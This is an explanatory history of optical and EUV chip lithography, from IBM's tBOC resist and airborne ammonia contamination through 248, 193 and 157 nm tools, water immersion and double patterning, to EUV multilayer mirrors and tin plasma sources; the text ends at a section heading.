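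IBM now had two ways to close a thirtyfold gap, each offering a roughly hundredfold improvement. At its plant in Burlington, Vermont, the engineer John Maltabes was helping to develop a 1-megabit memory chip with features one micrometre wide, and was considering whether to replace the lamps in the plant's Micraligns with excimer lasers. In 1983 he heard Willson present the tBOC resist to engineers from several IBM sites. Maltabes decided that it would be better to use the resist with the existing lamps, and went back to argue for ending his own laser project. Three months later his managers agreed and assigned him to work on the resist.

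Seeger says IBM chose lamps because they had proved reliable in factories. Lasers promised plenty of light, but they were at an early stage and the company doubted that they would run reliably. SPIE's *Richard Sandstrom* (2024), a tribute to a co-founder of the laser maker Cymer, supports that judgement, calling the lithography lasers that preceded Cymer's "highly unreliable". A prize notice has some reason to belittle its subject's predecessors, but this one also quotes a customer, Harry Levinson, who worked on one of the first pilot lines with excimer lasers. He remembers that, of the line's many problems, the laser was "our number one problem".

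IBM could keep the lamp only because the Micralign formed its image with curved mirrors, printing the mask's pattern at full size. Even after filtering, lamp light covers a band of wavelengths far too wide for a lens of one kind of glass. Mirrors have no colour error, so the same optics worked at any of the lamp's wavelengths. *Deep Ultraviolet High Resolution Lithography* (McCullough and Sewell, 1983) showed that projection tools already on the market could print features below a micrometre after a change of filter and resist. IBM still had to modify the machine for its first use in the deep ultraviolet, but it needed no laser or new lens glass.

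### Something in the air

In production trials at Burlington, the sensitivity of the tBOC resist varied widely. The engineers fitted more exact filters to the exposure tools, but the variation continued, which ruled out the lamp as the cause. By trial and error, they found that the sensitivity settled at a lower level if they left coated wafers standing in the factory for several hours, but they did not know why.

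Some wafers also formed what the engineers called skins, and a memory chip with a skin did not work. The top of the resist film stopped responding to light, so the developer could not remove it, while the resist directly underneath developed perfectly.

Over lunch in San Jose, a colleague who had worked on disk drives suggested that the cause was something in the air. His group had traced certain drive failures to airborne contaminants, had cured them with charcoal and fine-particle filters, and had spare filter units in a warehouse. Maltabes and Scott MacDonald, from Willson's team, took the units to Vermont. In filtered air the skins disappeared, and the resist's sensitivity was high and steady. Air pumped in from outside the building worked too, so the contaminant came from the factory. The megabit chip was due, so the Burlington plant did not wait to identify the contaminant. It kept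 coated wafers in filtered air until they entered the exposure tool, and IBM kept the practice a trade secret into the early 1990s.

Chemists later traced the problem to ammonia and related compounds, which are bases that seep into the film from above and neutralise the acid. One base molecule can disable one acid molecule, preventing the hundreds of reactions that the acid would have catalysed. Magenheim and Hansen, in *Investigation of airborne molecular base and ammonium off-gassed from cleanroom gloves*, list construction materials, filters, caulk, cleaning solutions and staff among the sources.

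The severity of this problem depended on the developer. Skins form in positive resists, in which the exposed areas have to dissolve. Ito (2008), in *Rise of chemical amplification resists from laboratory curiosity to paradigm*, writes that IBM mass-produced the megabit chip with the resist in negative mode. In that mode, the developer would wash away an unreacted surface layer with the rest of the unreacted film, leaving a thinner line but no skin. According to Ito, the worst of the crisis came later, when chemists developing positive resists for 248 nanometres found that a delay between exposure and bake ruined the pattern. He calls the problem "devastating" and writes that it threatened the future of the whole approach.

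IBM's first product made with the new resist, the 1-megabit chip, was in full production by 1986, and the company went on to make several million. Maltabes, Holmes and colleagues (1990), in *1X deep-UV lithography with chemical amplification for 1-micron DRAM production*, report an output of 100 wafers an hour, with lithography faults spoiling fewer than 5 per cent of the chips.

For the next memory chip, the 16-megabit, IBM put a protective coat over the resist, as *Manufacturing implementation of deep-UV lithography for 500-nm devices* (Poley, Norris and colleagues, 1992) describes. Other groups mixed additives into the resist. Measuring how polymers absorb vapour led to a more basic cure. In *Quantitation of airborne chemical contamination of chemically amplified resists*, Hinsberg, MacDonald and colleagues (1992) labelled N-methylpyrrolidone, a common solvent, with radioactive carbon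 and added it to clean air at ten parts per billion. The radioactivity in films left in the airstream showed how fast each one absorbed the solvent, which they could compare with how well the resist printed.

In *Molecular design for stabilization of chemical amplification resist toward airborne contamination* (1993), Ito, England and colleagues found that the uptake of airborne contaminants depended mainly on the polymer's glass transition temperature, the point at which it softens from a rigid glass. If the fab bakes the coated wafer hot enough, the softened chains can pack together more tightly and leave less room for vapour to enter. Chemists used this finding to design positive resists that tolerated factory air much better, and Ito credits these resists with winning over the rest of the industry. *Environmental Stability of 193 nm Single Layer Chemically Amplified Resists* (1999), from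 Bell Labs, describes further remedies, such as protecting groups that come off more easily.

Even so, the filters stayed in use. According to Semiconductor Digest, the industry's 2003 roadmap still called for less than 0.75 parts per billion of ammonia, amines and similar compounds in the air around lithography tools. A new part can meet every known requirement and still add new ones. The formulas for dose, absorption and focus contain no term for air quality, so IBM could not have predicted from them that its building materials could spoil a memory chip.

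### One glass, and a laser to suit it

While IBM was adapting a new resist to its old mirror tools, other companies were replacing theirs with steppers. The SPIE interview dates the end of full-size mirror projection to about 1985, just before IBM's megabit chip reached full production using that method. A 248-nanometre stepper needed a lens that worked at that wavelength, which brought back the colour error that the Micralign had avoided.

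John Bruning of AT&T, the parent of Bell Labs, proposed a solution in the patent *Deep-UV lithography*, which he first filed in June 1984. He made the lens entirely from fused silica, which is stable, lets deep-ultraviolet light through and can be shaped very precisely, rather than combining materials to cancel the error. He calculated that such a lens needed light with a wavelength spread of less than about 10 picometres, but every short-wavelength laser with enough power had a far broader band. Bruning therefore added a grating and an etalon to a krypton fluoride laser to narrow its output to about 5 picometres, rather than redesigning the lens to suit the laser, which the patent described as the obvious course.

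Patents have to present their ideas as surprising, but this one cites work from the late 1970s on narrowing the band of excimer lasers. It also puts the laser's natural band at about 1,000 picometres, roughly three times the figure later laser engineers give. The new idea seems to have been changing the light source to allow a simpler lens.

That decision also let opticians tune the laser's wavelength to suit the lens they had. A silica lens seldom comes out exactly as designed, and they would otherwise normally have to install, test, take apart and repolish it repeatedly.

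By 1986 Bell Labs had a working machine. *Performance Evaluation Of A Practical 248nm Wafer Stepper* (Walsh, Dunn and colleagues, 1987) describes how it combined a GCA stepper, an excimer laser and a lens from the optical firm Tropel to print features smaller than half a micrometre. Pol, Bennewitz and Clemens (1987) report in *0.5 μm Device Processing with Excimer Laser-Based Lithography* that it routinely resolved half-micrometre lines over a field 14.5 millimetres across, and 0.35-micrometre lines under laboratory conditions. At the machine's largest numerical aperture, 0.38, those widths correspond to k1 values of about 0.77 and 0.54, so there was plenty of room to improve resolution without changing the wavelength again. Bell Labs was already using the machine on a pilot production line.

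Other groups instead paired a broad-band laser with a lens of two materials that cancelled the colour error. Rothschild and Ehrlich list the drawbacks of the crystals available as the second material: lithium fluoride absorbs water from the air, magnesium fluoride splits light into two slightly different paths, and calcium fluoride developed coloured defects under the laser because of trace impurities. Kameyama and Ushida, who worked on such a lens, concluded in *Excimer Laser Stepper For Submicron Lithography* (1987) that a production machine also needed much more work on alignment, lasers and illumination.

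Narrowing the laser's range of wavelengths wasted energy and made the light more coherent, so its waves kept more closely in step. Coherent light interferes with itself and leaves a grainy pattern of bright and dark specks on the wafer. The Bell Labs group moved the laser spot between pulses so that the specks averaged out. The laser also used poisonous gas and its fans shook, so Bruning placed it away from the stepper and used moving mirrors to keep the beam on target.

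GCA then developed a commercial version. McCleary, Tompkins and colleagues (1988) write in *Performance Of A KrF Excimer Laser Stepper* that only excimer lasers had the spectral brightness, or power within a narrow band, that projection lenses needed at these wavelengths. Filtering a lamp to a bandwidth of a few picometres would have left hardly any light, because the lamp was already dim at 248 nanometres. The laser had been optional in tools that used mirrors, but an all-silica lens required it, whatever the resist.

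The lasers still had to become good enough for factories. Robert Akins and Richard Sandstrom founded Cymer in 1986 to build them. According to La Fontaine, the first krypton fluoride lasers for lithography fired 500 pulses a second, with a power of 5 watts and a bandwidth of 3 picometres. Sandstrom studied the shock waves that each electrical discharge sends through the laser gas. These waves bounce off the chamber walls and can disturb the next pulse if it comes too soon. He noticed the effect on slower lasers, where it did no harm, so he knew how to design chambers for faster ones. Levinson credits this work with bringing more productive exposure tools to market much earlier.

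### A quarter of a micrometre

Most chipmakers did not need these machines for several years after they appeared. *Photolithography at 193 nm* (Rothschild, Goodman and colleagues, 1992) noted that steppers with 365-nanometre lamps were then printing both the 4-megabit and the 16-megabit memory chips. Akins had expected the change to lasers much sooner, but he told Laser Focus World in 1997 (*Lithography market challenges manufacturers*) that engineers had kept finding tricks to extend the lamp's use.

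The tricks became too expensive at about 0.3 micrometres. An analyst at the research firm Dataquest told the magazine that at this size a deep-ultraviolet tool had the same total cost of ownership as a 365-nanometre one. Microprocessor makers switched early, but memory makers, who earned less on each chip, kept their lamps as long as they could. Most memory makers planned to begin production at 0.25 micrometres in early 1998, although Nikon had announced a laser scanner for that size in March 1995 (Laser Focus World, *Excimer-based step-and-repeat scanner achieves 0.25-µm resolution*, 1995). The timing of the switch therefore depended as much on cost as on whether the parts were ready.

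IBM had adopted its resist to make up for a dim lamp, but a sensitive resist was still useful with the laser. The dose depends on total energy, and the laser's pulses were so short that its average power was only a few watts. In 1988 Rothschild and Ehrlich had written that sensitivity, the first concern with lamps, was "well down on the list" for lasers, whose pulses were each some ten million times as intense as lamp light.

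Their review describes one group that had printed 0.35-micrometre lines in a simple acrylic resist with a dose of 32 joules per square centimetre. At that dose, a wafer 150 millimetres across would need about 5,700 joules, the entire output of a 5-watt laser for 19 minutes. Bell Labs used one of the two novolac resists that were clear enough, as the top layer of a three-layer stack, and needed only 0.12 joules per square centimetre. Even then, if a tenth of the laser's light reached the wafer, the exposure would take more than 40 seconds. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Chemical amplification photoresist* (2022) states that the first krypton fluoride lasers were so weak that resists had to be about ten times more sensitive than those for mercury lamps. A tenfold gain in sensitivity would have cut the Bell Labs exposure to about four seconds.

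The laser worked in the laboratory and the new resist in the factory, each without the other, but volume production at 0.25 micrometres used both. *Photoresist technology for 0.25-um lithography*, written in 1996 while the first factories for this feature size were being built, treated deep-ultraviolet light and chemically amplified resists as a single requirement. It also recommended that the factories' designers consider leaving extra space for the special tools and processes involved.

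By the early 1990s, other firms had developed their own versions of IBM's resist. They could do so because the inventors' patent covered only the tBOC material, not the general idea. This was partly because George Smith, a chemist at 3M, had already patented a resist with a very similar mechanism. IBM also had a reason to share its resists. It was buying more of its exposure tools from other firms, and since a tool and its resist have to suit each other, the toolmakers and their other customers needed access to the best resists. In the mid-1990s IBM transferred its second- and third-generation resists to outside firms. According to Distillations, specialised resist makers had more resources and stronger incentives to improve them.

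Several companies could now supply the resist, but almost all the lasers came from Cymer. Akins put its share of the deep-ultraviolet market at 90 per cent in 1997, and an investment analyst said that only Cymer had a laser really fit for production. Its sales rose from 18 million dollars in 1995 to 65 million in 1996. Nikon and Canon had both invested in the company, and the American industry consortium Sematech had helped pay for the model that most customers were ordering. Cymer still failed to keep up with orders for six quarters in a row. Komatsu's first lithography laser dates from 1987, according to its successor Gigaphoton, but the company did not ship a mass-production model until 1997, when it could build ten a year.

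## 193 nanometres, the abandoned 157 and the turn to water immersion

Laboratories had already been working on 193-nanometre lithography for years when memory makers bought their first 248-nanometre tools in the late 1990s. The resist and the lens took longer than the laser, which was the easiest part because an argon fluoride laser is largely a krypton fluoride laser with a different gas.

### 193 nanometres: a clear polymer and a glass that shrank

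Resists for 248 nanometres were based on polyhydroxystyrene, which has a benzene ring on every link of its chain. The electrons shared by the ring's six carbon atoms absorb ultraviolet light in separate bands. A photon of 248-nanometre light carries 5.0 electronvolts, which falls in a gap between two bands, so the polymer is clear at that wavelength. At 193 nanometres a photon carries 6.4 electronvolts, in the range where the ring absorbs most strongly, and the polymer is opaque.

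The acrylic polymers that replaced it have no such rings. They contain carbon cages that help them withstand plasma, and these cages let 193-nanometre light through because they have only single bonds. The new resist took longer to develop than planned, according to *Higher NA, complex RET are stretching optical lithography to the limit* (Resor, 2002).

The 193-nanometre laser damaged fused silica, the lens glass used at 248 nanometres. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looked at a used silica lens between crossed polarisers, which reveal stress in glass, and saw a ring of fringes around the edge of the area the beam had crossed. According to Laser Focus World's *Materials challenge 193 nm optics*, the laser had broken bonds in the glass, and they re-formed in a denser arrangement. This compaction changes the shape of the lens and distorts the image.

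The damage grows with the square of the light's intensity, so spreading a beam over twice the area cuts the damage to a quarter. The optical firm Tropel designed a lens that kept the beam spread out inside the glass. Glassmakers also developed grades of silica that compacted less, and reduced its absorption coefficient to 0.002 per centimetre, close to the goal of 0.001.

In *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, a trade history in Semiconductor Digest, the management researchers Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner instead credit calcium fluoride as the new lens material that overcame the absorption problem. Optical engineers describe a smaller role for it. Laser Focus World reports that in lenses combining mirrors and glass, most elements were fused silica and designers used little or no calcium fluoride. Lenses without mirrors needed some of it to reduce colour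 error. According to Laser Focus World's *All-calcium fluoride system uses 157-nm light*, sixteen machines around the world used Tropel's 193-nanometre lens for resist development, which contained only fused silica. In *Optical materials in DUV lithographic projection exposure systems*, Anchutkin and Belsky also find that silica dominates and that calcium fluoride's share has been falling.

In 2002 Resor called calcium fluoride a critical component and reported fears that a shortage would limit the supply of 193-nanometre scanners the following year. Better silica solved most of the transparency problem, but calcium fluoride was still used to correct colour errors. A laser with a narrower range of wavelengths could reduce the need for that correction.

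### What 157 nanometres lacked

A fluorine laser emits light of 157 nanometres, only 19 per cent shorter than 193. The industry's 1997 roadmap left this wavelength out. It came back into consideration after the favoured successors to 193 nanometres, extreme ultraviolet and electron beams, made little progress in 1998 and Intel proposed it at a meeting in Japan, according to Higashikawa (東川) in *半導体 R&D システムのオープン化* ("Opening up semiconductor R&D"), a case study from Hitotsubashi University.

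The 1999 plan for 157-nanometre lithography allowed two years between full-size prototype tools in 2003 and chip production in 2005, although several parts did not yet exist. At 248 nanometres, nine years had passed between an early commercial stepper in 1988 and quarter-micrometre production in 1997. The industry expected to need three or four years at 193 nanometres.

Ordinary fused silica absorbs too much light at 157 nanometres, so lenses had to be made entirely of calcium fluoride, as ASML explained when it delivered the first full-field tool. Lenses for 193 nanometres used little of it. The largest elements required flawless crystals about 250 millimetres across, and each crystal took about three months to make.

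In 2001 the American standards institute NIST reported that calcium fluoride has an intrinsic birefringence, meaning that even in a stress-free crystal the refractive index depends on the light's polarisation and direction. The lens therefore forms slightly different images from different polarisations. The effect was about four times as severe in 157-nanometre lenses as in 193-nanometre ones. Peter Silverman, who directed the development of lithography equipment at Intel, said in *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003) that everyone had at first blamed stress in the crystal and expected a stress-free one to cure the problem.

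Lens designers found a remedy in less than a year. They combined elements cut along different crystal directions so that the elements' errors largely cancelled. But this required crystals in an orientation that was harder to polish, and each crystal took three months, so Silverman estimated a delay of six to twelve months.

Masks also need a pellicle, a transparent cover held a few millimetres from the pattern so that dust lands out of focus and does not print. The pellicle is usually a thin polymer film, but 157-nanometre light destroyed these films. DuPont Photomasks explored more than 58 polymers and 300 formulations in two and a half years. By 2002 its best film lasted for several wafers, and Resor wrote that it needed to last a hundred times longer. The alternative was a plate of fused silica 0.8 millimetres thick, with fluorine added to make it clearer. A cover that thick acts as another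 lens element, so any sag or unevenness distorts the image.

Resist chemists made faster progress. Asahi Glass, drawing on its experience with fluorine compounds, made a polymer that let about 80 per cent of the light through a film 250 nanometres thick, as much as production resists did at their longer wavelengths. A resist based on this polymer needed a dose of only 8 mJ/cm², but it still did not withstand etching well enough.

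Oxygen and water vapour absorb 157-nanometre light too. Toolmakers had to fill the whole light path with pure nitrogen or helium and hold both contaminants to around a part per million or less. They also had to keep vapours from the exposed resist off the lens.

### Who stopped the programme, and what it had cost

In May 2003, Intel became the first to drop 157 nanometres from its plans, a month after ASML had shipped its first full-field tool for that wavelength to IMEC. Silverman said that none of the tools, pellicles or masks would be ready in time for Intel's 2007 chips. The technology could still be used later, but each delay left fewer chip generations over which to recover the cost.

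IBM and Texas Instruments still supported 157 nanometres in public, and the crystal maker Schott Lithotec insisted that it could deliver suitable lens material by 2007. Knapp, a Schott executive, pointed out that Intel's alternative, 193-nanometre tools with an NA of 0.93, would not work for memory makers. Intel's processors for 2007 needed lines about 65 nanometres wide in the densest patterns, which required a k1 of 0.31. This was difficult but feasible. Memory chips needed 45-nanometre lines, which at the same NA required a k1 of 0.22, below the physical limit of 0.25.

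IMEC gave up on 157 nm in January 2004. According to Higashikawa, its tool had run stably for four months without the contamination engineers had feared, but IMEC judged that production was still four years away. The American-led consortium Sematech ended its work in June. The Japanese consortium Selete received its full-field tool from Canon in July and kept using it for years. It even developed chip processes with the machine, which suggests that the resist had become usable. The programme had partly solved most of its problems by the time it ended, but the solutions would not have been ready together in time.

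Estimates of the money spent vary widely. An editorial, *The 157-nm Good/Bad News from Intel* (2003), cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for exposure-tool makers and adds that suppliers of crystals, resists, pellicles and inspection equipment also lost money. InternetNews' *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation* reports that companies had invested "billions". Both figures could be right, since the larger one covers more companies, but neither source gives a breakdown. The losses were also uneven. ASML and its German suppliers had relied heavily on public money, and ASML persuaded customers to switch their orders to 193-nanometre machines. Canon, which had planned to invest over 40 million dollars in its crystal subsidiary, had to keep supporting Selete's tool.

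### How water raises the numerical aperture above 1

Numerical aperture has an exact definition:

NA = n × sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the lens's axis and the steepest ray that reaches the wafer, and n is the refractive index of whatever fills the gap between them. Air has an index of about 1 and a sine cannot exceed 1, so a dry lens cannot have an NA above 1. Steeper rays would reflect back into the glass at the flat bottom of the lens. In practice, even an NA of 0.93 was difficult and expensive to achieve.

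Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at this wavelength, so a lens with the same sin θ of 0.93 reaches an NA of 1.34 in water. The industry settled at 1.35. With a k1 of 0.27, the narrowest line shrinks from 56 nanometres (0.27 × 193 / 0.93) to about 39. The 45-nanometre lines that were impossible for a dry lens require a k1 of only 0.31 with immersion.

The gain comes from the lens and the water together. Adding water under an existing lens leaves the NA unchanged, because the rays bend towards the axis as they enter the water and sin θ falls by the same factor as n rises. The smaller angles still increase the depth of focus. SPIE's *193nm immersion lithography* reports roughly double the depth for 90-nanometre lines at an NA of 0.75.

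Water slows light, which shortens the wavelength from 193 nanometres to 134 but leaves the frequency unchanged. *Optical lithography* (Lin, 2006) explains that a photon's energy depends only on its frequency, and that this energy determines how light interacts with materials. The light therefore behaves as before in the laser, mask, lens glass and resist. A change to 157 nanometres raises the photon energy, so it required new materials throughout.

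### Burn Lin's case

Microscope makers had used immersion since the nineteenth century, and inventors patented versions for lithography from 1980 onwards. They generally proposed oils, which were viscous and not transparent enough. By the late 1990s the idea was almost forgotten. Michael Switkes and Mordechai Rothschild of Lincoln Laboratory revived it in 2001 as a way to extend 157-nanometre lithography, using a fluorinated liquid. They mentioned in passing that pure water would work at 193 nanometres.

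In 2002 Burn Lin, who led lithography at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, argued at the field's main conference that 193-nanometre lithography with water would outperform dry 157-nanometre lithography. He also made the case at a symposium devoted to 157. His later slides, *Immersion & EUV Lithography*, list five advantages of the water approach. One is a shorter wavelength, since 193-nanometre light has a wavelength of 134 nanometres in water. The other four are problems with 157 nanometres that it avoids: calcium fluoride supply, resist absorption and etching, the nitrogen-filled light path, and the rigid pellicle.

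| Part | 157 nanometres, dry | 193 nanometres, with water |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | new fluorine laser | existing argon fluoride laser |
| Lens material | calcium fluoride only | mostly fused silica |
| Lens design | new, with mirrors | existing at first; new, with mirrors, above an NA of 1 |
| Mask | silica with added fluorine | existing |
| Pellicle | rigid silica plate | existing polymer film |
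| Resist | new fluorinated polymers | existing, with a protective coat at first |
| Light path | nitrogen without oxygen or moisture | a layer of water above the wafer |

The first immersion test machines could use existing optics, masks and resists, but the full gain in resolution needed new lenses, and resists soon had to change as well. *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* (Hofman, 2023), an ASML account, therefore goes too far in saying that all the existing optics, masks and resists could stay in use. Still, these changes were smaller and did not all have to arrive at once.

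### Bubbles, stains and leaching

Early sketches, including Lin's, showed the whole wafer in a bath. A scanner's stage accelerates sharply and has to swap wafers quickly, which is hard with a tank of water on top. In 2002, Soichi Owa of Nikon presented a better arrangement, from a patent application that two colleagues had filed. Water fills only the narrow gap under the lens, and surface tension holds it in place as the wafer moves. ASML's version surrounds the last lens element with a ring called an immersion hood. According to Hofman, work on the hood eventually allowed the wafer to move three times as fast with a tenth of the defects.

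Critics worried most about bubbles, which deflect the light and distort the pattern beneath them. Toolmakers remove dissolved gas from the water so small bubbles dissolve before they do harm. Nikon's test images showed no scattering from microbubbles, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SPIE Microlithography Report* (2003). Larger bubbles still formed at the wafer's edge, where water swirled into the gap between the wafer and its holder.

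The water also left stains and carried particles. Lin describes how TSMC dealt with both. Rinsing a wafer after exposure cut stain defects from 170 to 70 in one test. The engineers also studied where the hood dropped particles and changed the order in which the tool exposed the fields, so that most particles landed on areas it had already printed. With all measures combined, one batch averaged 4.8 defects per wafer. The new exposure order reduced the tool's output by about 15 per cent, and Lin proposed sealing the edge of the wafer to make that order unnecessary.

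The acid-releasing compound in the resist can leach into the water, weakening the resist and contaminating the lens. Water also soaks into the resist and swells it. Chipmakers first covered the resist with a transparent topcoat. Removing early topcoats required a separate solvent and an extra processing step, but later ones washed off in the ordinary developer. Chemists then designed resists that leached so little that they needed no topcoat.

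TSMC also tested whether the remaining defects outweighed the benefits. It printed one layer of a memory test chip with a dry tool on some wafers and an immersion tool on others. Of 142 chips on a wafer, 62 worked with the dry tool and 72 with immersion, because the greater depth of focus prevented more failures than the water caused. The result comes from a single development batch and from immersion's chief advocate, but it compares the two methods on the same product.

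Cost was another objection, and Intel was the main doubter, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor industry ready to take 193-nanometer plunge*. Chipmakers and suppliers still chose immersion when they met in Los Angeles in January 2004 to compare the candidates. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* (2004) calls it the conservative choice because it required much smaller changes to manufacturing than its rivals.

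### Why the detour was quick

ASML made its first immersion exposure in October 2003, on a converted dry scanner. By December 2004 TSMC had made working chips on an immersion tool, as *TSMC Verifies Fully Functional 90 Nanometer Chips Using Immersion Lithography Tools* (2004) reports. Tools with an NA of 1.2 followed in 2006, and tools with an NA of 1.35 in 2007, the year Intel had once planned to use 157-nanometre light. By August 2023 ASML had shipped more than 1,100 immersion systems.

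Higashikawa attributes much of this speed to how short each experiment was. An engineer working on immersion defects could expose a wafer, inspect it and try again within days, while a crystal grower who changed the process waited months to see the result. Many chipmakers could also work on the defects at once, using converted tools and inspection equipment they already owned. Defects fell by a factor of about a hundred in less than a year.

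The whole 157-nanometre generation failed because progress on lasers and resists could not make up for late crystals and pellicles. Chips kept improving because there was another way to improve resolution, water immersion at 193 nanometres, and most of the parts for it were already in factories. The failed programme contributed to immersion at 193 nanometres, since engineers had studied lenses with mirrors for 157 nanometres and had revived immersion to extend that generation.

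Immersion also benefited from luck. Water happens to be clear at 193 nanometres, though it is opaque at 157. It also has a high refractive index and strong surface tension, and chip factories already purified it in bulk.

The industry then tried to extend immersion by replacing water with liquids of higher refractive index, but failed. The numerical aperture cannot exceed the lowest refractive index among the lens, the liquid and the resist. The fused silica used for lenses has an index of about 1.56, so a liquid with an index of 1.65 needed a new lens material to achieve its full benefit, and going further required a new resist as well. The extension therefore needed up to three new materials, where water immersion had needed one. Rothschild writes in *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* that the clear liquids available offered too small a gain to justify the investment, and that hopes for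 them lasted until late 2008.

### Printing one layer in several steps

With the wavelength and NA fixed and k1 at 0.27, just above its single-exposure limit of 0.25, engineers could hardly fit lines any closer together in one exposure. Multiple patterning avoids this limit by building up a dense pattern from sparser ones.

In the most direct method, the chipmaker prints every second line, etches it into a layer below the resist, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in between. Another method, self-aligned double patterning, uses one exposure to print lines at twice the final spacing. The chipmaker coats these lines with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. Removing the original lines leaves two thin walls for each one. Rothschild gives an effective k1 of 0.15 for this method, which corresponds to lines of about 21 nanometres at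 an NA of 1.35. The same tools print 39-nanometre lines in one exposure.

The argument over whether double exposure would cost less than a shorter wavelength began before 157-nanometre lithography failed. Eli Yablonovitch, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hogan that a double exposure was equivalent to halving the wavelength, but that a tool with half the wavelength would cost far more than twice as much. Tony Yen of Sematech replied that chipmakers would pay for double exposure twice, through extra masks and lost output.

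Both had a point. Lin calculated that splitting a layer in two requires twice as many processing steps, tools and masks. A scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour can finish at most 100 an hour if each needs two passes. Some patterns cannot be split between just two masks. If three contact holes are all too close to one another, each needs its own mask.

Alignment errors also become size errors. If the second set of lines lands slightly to one side, the gaps on that side shrink and those on the other side grow. When chipmakers align each exposure to an earlier one instead of to a common reference, the errors accumulate. Lin shows them growing more than fivefold along a chain of six alignments. In 2008, ASML responded by introducing a new family of scanners with magnetically levitated stages and more precise position sensors. The faster stages also recovered some of the lost output.

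Chipmakers accepted these costs for years, and Chinese firms without access to newer tools still depend on the method. Lin foresaw in 2006 that the expense would create an opportunity for extreme ultraviolet, which could print such layers in a single exposure because its wavelength is much shorter.

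## Extreme ultraviolet: a generation in which almost every part was new

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres used in immersion tools. Resolution improves by a smaller factor because EUV optics have a lower numerical aperture (NA). In the first production tools, with an NA of 0.33, wavelength / NA is 41 nanometres, compared with 143 for water immersion. EUV therefore prints lines about 3.5 times finer at the same k1. To achieve this, toolmakers had to replace the light source, the lens, the mask and the air inside the machine.

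### Why the parts changed together

A photon of EUV light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, carries about 92 electronvolts. That is enough to knock electrons out of any material, so even glass and air absorb the light. A layer of silica one micrometre thick stops virtually all of it, so the tool has to focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. A few millimetres of air would stop it too, so the mirrors, mask and wafer sit in a vacuum.

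The mask also has to be a mirror, with the circuit pattern on top in a material that absorbs the light. Light strikes it at a slant, because otherwise the beam would reflect straight back. Because of the slant, the raised pattern casts small shadows, and its image can shift sideways when the wafer is slightly out of focus.

The light source also had to be new. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, neither lamps nor lasers could produce extreme ultraviolet light directly, so the company makes it from a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons.

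IBM had used its new resist in an old mirror tool, and the first immersion experiments used existing lenses. An EUV factory tool could not rely on older equipment in this way. In the laboratory, however, researchers tested EUV mirrors and resists with light from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that emit a wide range of wavelengths. They did this decades before anyone had a light source that would fit in a factory.

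### Mirrors that fixed the wavelength

An ordinary metal mirror reflects almost no EUV light that strikes it head-on. EUV mirrors instead have more than 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and each boundary between layers reflects a little of the light. A pair of layers is about 7 nanometres thick, roughly half the light's wavelength. Light reflected from one pair therefore travels about one wavelength further than light from the pair above, so the waves reinforce one another.

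A good extreme ultraviolet mirror reflects less than 70 per cent of the light, and a lithography tool needs many of them. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts four mirrors that direct light onto the mask and six that project the image. The fraction of light that survives is the reflectivity of one mirror raised to the power of the number of mirrors.

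| Reflectivity of each mirror | After 4 mirrors | After 6 mirrors | After 10 mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| 67% | 20.2% | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| 70% | 24.0% | 11.8% | 2.8% |

Raising the reflectivity from 65 to 70 per cent would double the light after ten mirrors.

The actual losses are greater because the mask is another imperfect mirror, apertures block part of the beam, and real mirrors fall short of their peak reflectivity. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, calculate that printing 100 wafers an hour takes about 0.55 watts at the wafer and more than 200 watts from the source, so less than 0.3 per cent of the light reaches the wafer. Shintake estimates that producing the light takes about a megawatt of electricity.

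The mirrors also determined the wavelength. Silicon absorbs strongly below 12.4 nanometres, so molybdenum-silicon mirrors work best just above that. They reflect only a narrow band, about 2 per cent of the wavelength wide, and the source has to emit within it. *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) describes how this ruled out indium as a fuel. Indium melts at 157 degrees Celsius, which would have made the source easier to build than with tin, and it converted laser light about as efficiently. But its emission peaked at 14.5 nanometres, where the mirrors reflect poorly.

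### How the tin source works

Molten tin leaves a nozzle as a thin jet and breaks up into tiny drops. In an example from Fomenkov and colleagues, about 100 of these drops merge to form each droplet, about 30 micrometres across. The source fires 50,000 droplets a second across a vacuum chamber, 1.5 millimetres apart, and each must arrive within about 2 micrometres of its intended position. Running continuously, the source would use roughly 0.4 kilograms of tin a day.

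A weak laser pulse, the pre-pulse, first spreads each tin droplet into a disc or a thin cloud. The droplet is only 30 micrometres wide, while the main laser beam is about 100 micrometres wide at its focus, so most of the beam's light would miss the droplet if it weren't spread out to fill the beam. The main pulse, a much stronger one from a carbon dioxide laser, then turns the tin into plasma, and tin ions that have lost many of their electrons emit light near 13.5 nanometres.

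A curved mirror called the collector gathers this light and focuses it through a small opening into the rest of the tool. The collector is close to the exploding tin, which would soon coat or erode it without protection. Low-pressure hydrogen in the chamber slows the tin ions. Some of the hydrogen also splits into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror to form a gas called stannane. Pumps must remove this gas quickly, because it can break down and deposit the tin again. The hydrogen also absorbs some of the EUV light, and designers typically accept a loss of 20 to 30 per cent.

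More power makes several of these jobs harder. Each explosion pushes on the next droplet, so the droplets have to travel faster to stay far enough apart, which requires higher gas pressure behind the tin. More plasma also heats and thins the hydrogen that protects the collector.

Developers also tried a rival source that made the plasma with an electric discharge. Its electrodes and other parts were close to the plasma, and Farrar and colleagues thought the heat was too difficult to handle at high power. They were comparing it with their own product, but the industry also decided against the discharge source.

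### From a synchrotron to 250 watts

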